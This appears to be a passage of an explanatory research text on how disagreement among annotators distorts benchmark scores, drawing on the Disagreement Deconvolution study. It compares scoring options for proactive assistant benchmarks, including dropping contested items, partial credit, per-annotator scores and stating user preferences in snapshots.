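A ranking can stay the same even when the scores behind it are much too high. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues examined this in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), using tasks such as recognising toxic comments. Their method compares each prediction with individual annotators' opinions, after allowing for people sometimes contradicting themselves.

They call the answer a person would give most often the person's primary label. To estimate how often a label differs from it, they use cases where the same annotator labelled the same item twice. If annotators contradict themselves at a rate r, and each label has a probability f of differing from the primary one, then for a yes-or-no question

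r = 2f − 2f²

so

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In one group of toxic comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an f of about 0.18. The method then removes that much noise from the observed votes:

corrected share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

If six of ten annotators called a comment toxic, the corrected share is about 65%. The comment is still contested, but slightly less than in the raw votes.

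Gordon and colleagues applied this to an imaginary model that always predicts the majority label. The model would score 100% on every task under the usual scoring method. The table shows its accuracy against individual annotators' primary labels.

| Task | Accuracy against individuals |
|---|---|
| Credibility of articles | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.5% |
| Objects in images | 91.1% |
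| Meaning of an ambiguous word | 99.7% |

Combining annotators' labels by vote loses little information when annotators mostly agree, as they do about which meaning of a word fits a sentence. It hides a lot of disagreement when they judge whether an article is credible. Judging offers of help is probably more like judging credibility than choosing a word's meaning, although nobody has measured this.

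They also rescored a real model for detecting toxic comments:

| | Against majority labels | Against individuals |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |

ROC AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The imaginary model reached only 0.734, so the real model had almost no room to improve without knowing whose opinion it was predicting. Precision hardly changed, but recall fell sharply because many comments that most people found harmless had offended somebody, and these count as misses when the model is scored against individuals. An assistant's recall could fall in the same way if many needs were felt only by a minority.

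The correction is imperfect. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, where those annotators' usual answers were fairly clear. The correction brought accuracy 27% closer to the value calculated from those answers, and ROC AUC 36% closer. They rescored only one real model, so their study provides no evidence about rankings.

None of these experiments covers proactive assistants. The nearest equivalent is the comparison by Fu and colleagues on ProactiveBench, where human experts rescored two assistants that a panel of models had already scored. Both assistants scored one to two points lower, and their order did not change. A useful test would have new annotators judge all the assistants on a benchmark, including eager and reserved ones, and then recalculate the whole results table.

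### Leaving contested items out

The simplest response is to drop items that annotators disagree on. In the 100-snapshot example, dropping all 40 contested snapshots would give both assistants 100%, hiding a difference that users would notice every day.

Builders can't remove contested items so cleanly, because three votes don't reliably identify them. A three-vote panel is unanimous on 28% of 60:40 questions, so keeping only unanimous items would leave about 11 of the 40 contested snapshots in the set. The eager assistant would then score about 96 and the reserved one 88, each more than 10 points higher than before, with no change in either assistant.

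Dropping contested items can also remove most of what a benchmark is meant to test. Gordon and colleagues cite a set of 24,000 tweets in which most coders labelled 5% as hate speech, but were unanimous about only 1.3%. Keeping only the unanimous cases would discard about three quarters of the hate speech. They object to this filtering because it removes the hardest cases and hides opinions that users still hold.

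Reporting contested items separately avoids this loss. The two assistants would have equal scores on the clear snapshots and very different ones on the contested snapshots, which shows that they differ in style rather than in basic competence. But the score on contested items would be less precise. If annotators also get 5% of clear judgements wrong, panels would split on about 29 of the contested snapshots and 9 of the clear ones. A score based on all the split snapshots would have a margin of error of up to ±16 points, and almost a quarter of those snapshots would actually be clear.

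More votes would help, but only the uncertain items need them. Each comment in the toxic comment dataset received between 4 and 10 labels, with more where uncertainty was highest. A benchmark builder could do the same by starting with three annotators and adding more when they disagree.

### Giving credit for the share of votes

A benchmark can give partial credit on contested items instead of dropping them. If two of three annotators accept an offer, the assistant earns 2/3 of a point for making it and 1/3 for staying silent. The eager assistant's score, averaged over many panels, is 84 and the reserved one's is 76, the same as when they are scored against individual users. The score also varies less from panel to panel, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points instead of 3.0.

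Scoring against individual votes requires no new labels if the builders kept the votes, as Lu and colleagues did for their reward model's data. The main drawback is that nobody can score 100%, so builders have to publish the highest possible score alongside the results. On the 120 entries used to test the reward model, a judge that matched every majority label would match 97% of the individual votes if annotators had split on 10 entries, and 92% if they had split on 30.

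Another option is to have the assistant predict the share of people who would accept, then compare its prediction with the votes. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which is also the formula for a reward model's training loss. It can reveal differences that F1 does not. *SafeWebUH at SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) compared two ways of modelling disagreement about derogatory text. On tweets about Brexit, one of them did not improve F1 but reduced cross-entropy by 0.14.

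However, three votes are a crude target for such predictions. If 60% of people would accept an offer, the share among three annotators has a standard error of 28 percentage points, and with 20 annotators it is still 11. Gordon and colleagues' more basic objection is that a system often has to make a single decision. A model could predict perfectly that 60% of parents want the school's call put through, but the phone still has to ring or stay silent. Partial credit scores that decision, which cross-entropy leaves out because it scores only the forecast.

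### Reporting a score for each annotator

An average score can hide large differences in how well an assistant suits different people. Xu and Jurgens describe a move towards measures calculated separately for each annotator. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) uses two versions of F1. The annotator-level version averages each person's score, so everyone counts equally. The global version pools all the labels, which gives more weight to people who labelled more.

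Pooling all the labels can give a very different score from averaging the annotators' individual scores. Suppose annotator A labels 800 snapshots and annotator B labels 200, and an assistant agrees with A 90% of the time and with B 60%. Its pooled accuracy is 84%, but the average of the two annotators' scores is 75%. Publishing both individual scores would be more informative than either figure, because it would show that the assistant serves people like B badly.

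*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models that predict each annotator's answers did worse on people who disagreed more with the other annotators. Normalised squared error was more than 0.02 higher for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 24. The researchers had also expected the models to do worse on people with less training data, but found no significant effect. Collecting more labels from people with unusual preferences may therefore not be enough to make an assistant serve them well.

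To report the range of annotators' scores, builders must record who gave each label and collect enough labels from each person. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* couldn't calculate the annotator-level score for one of its comparison models because the predictions for each annotator weren't available. HALO's annotators gave an average of 400 verdicts each, or only 40 per model. With 40 verdicts each on a model with a 73% acceptance rate, twenty annotators with identical standards would produce highest and lowest scores about 26 points apart by chance. A published range would need to account for this, or readers would mistake sampling error for differences in taste.

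### Writing the preference into the snapshot

Builders can also prevent some disagreement by stating the user's preferences in the snapshot. If the snapshot records that this parent wants calls from the school put through at any time, annotators no longer have to imagine how they would feel. Suppose such statements raise agreement on the 40 contested snapshots from 60% to 90%. With a panel of three, the expected score for an assistant that follows them would then be 98.9 instead of 85.9.

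A user profile helps an annotator choose a label only if it covers the preference that the label depends on. The profiles in PIRA-Bench describe the user's socio-economic status, preferences and characteristics, and in some cases they rule out every suggestion, so the correct response is to suggest nothing. But knowing that a parent is wealthy doesn't help an annotator decide whether the phone should ring during a medical appointment.

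A single stated preference can also favour one style of assistant. If every profile describes someone who welcomes interruptions, an assistant that always offers help will do well without reading the profiles. Builders can prevent this by pairing each contested snapshot with two users who want opposite things. An assistant that always helps and one that never does would each be right half the time, and only an assistant that used the profile could do better. This doubles the number of snapshots annotators have to label.

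Stating the user's preference in the profile changes what the benchmark measures. If the profile says to put the school's calls through during meetings, an assistant that does so is following an instruction. Real users rarely write such instructions in advance, so their assistants would have to work out the preference from past behaviour or ask about it. To test that, the snapshot could instead include evidence of the preference, such as a record showing that the parent answered the school's last three calls during meetings. Some annotators would take that as a clear sign and others would not, so part of the original disagreement would return.
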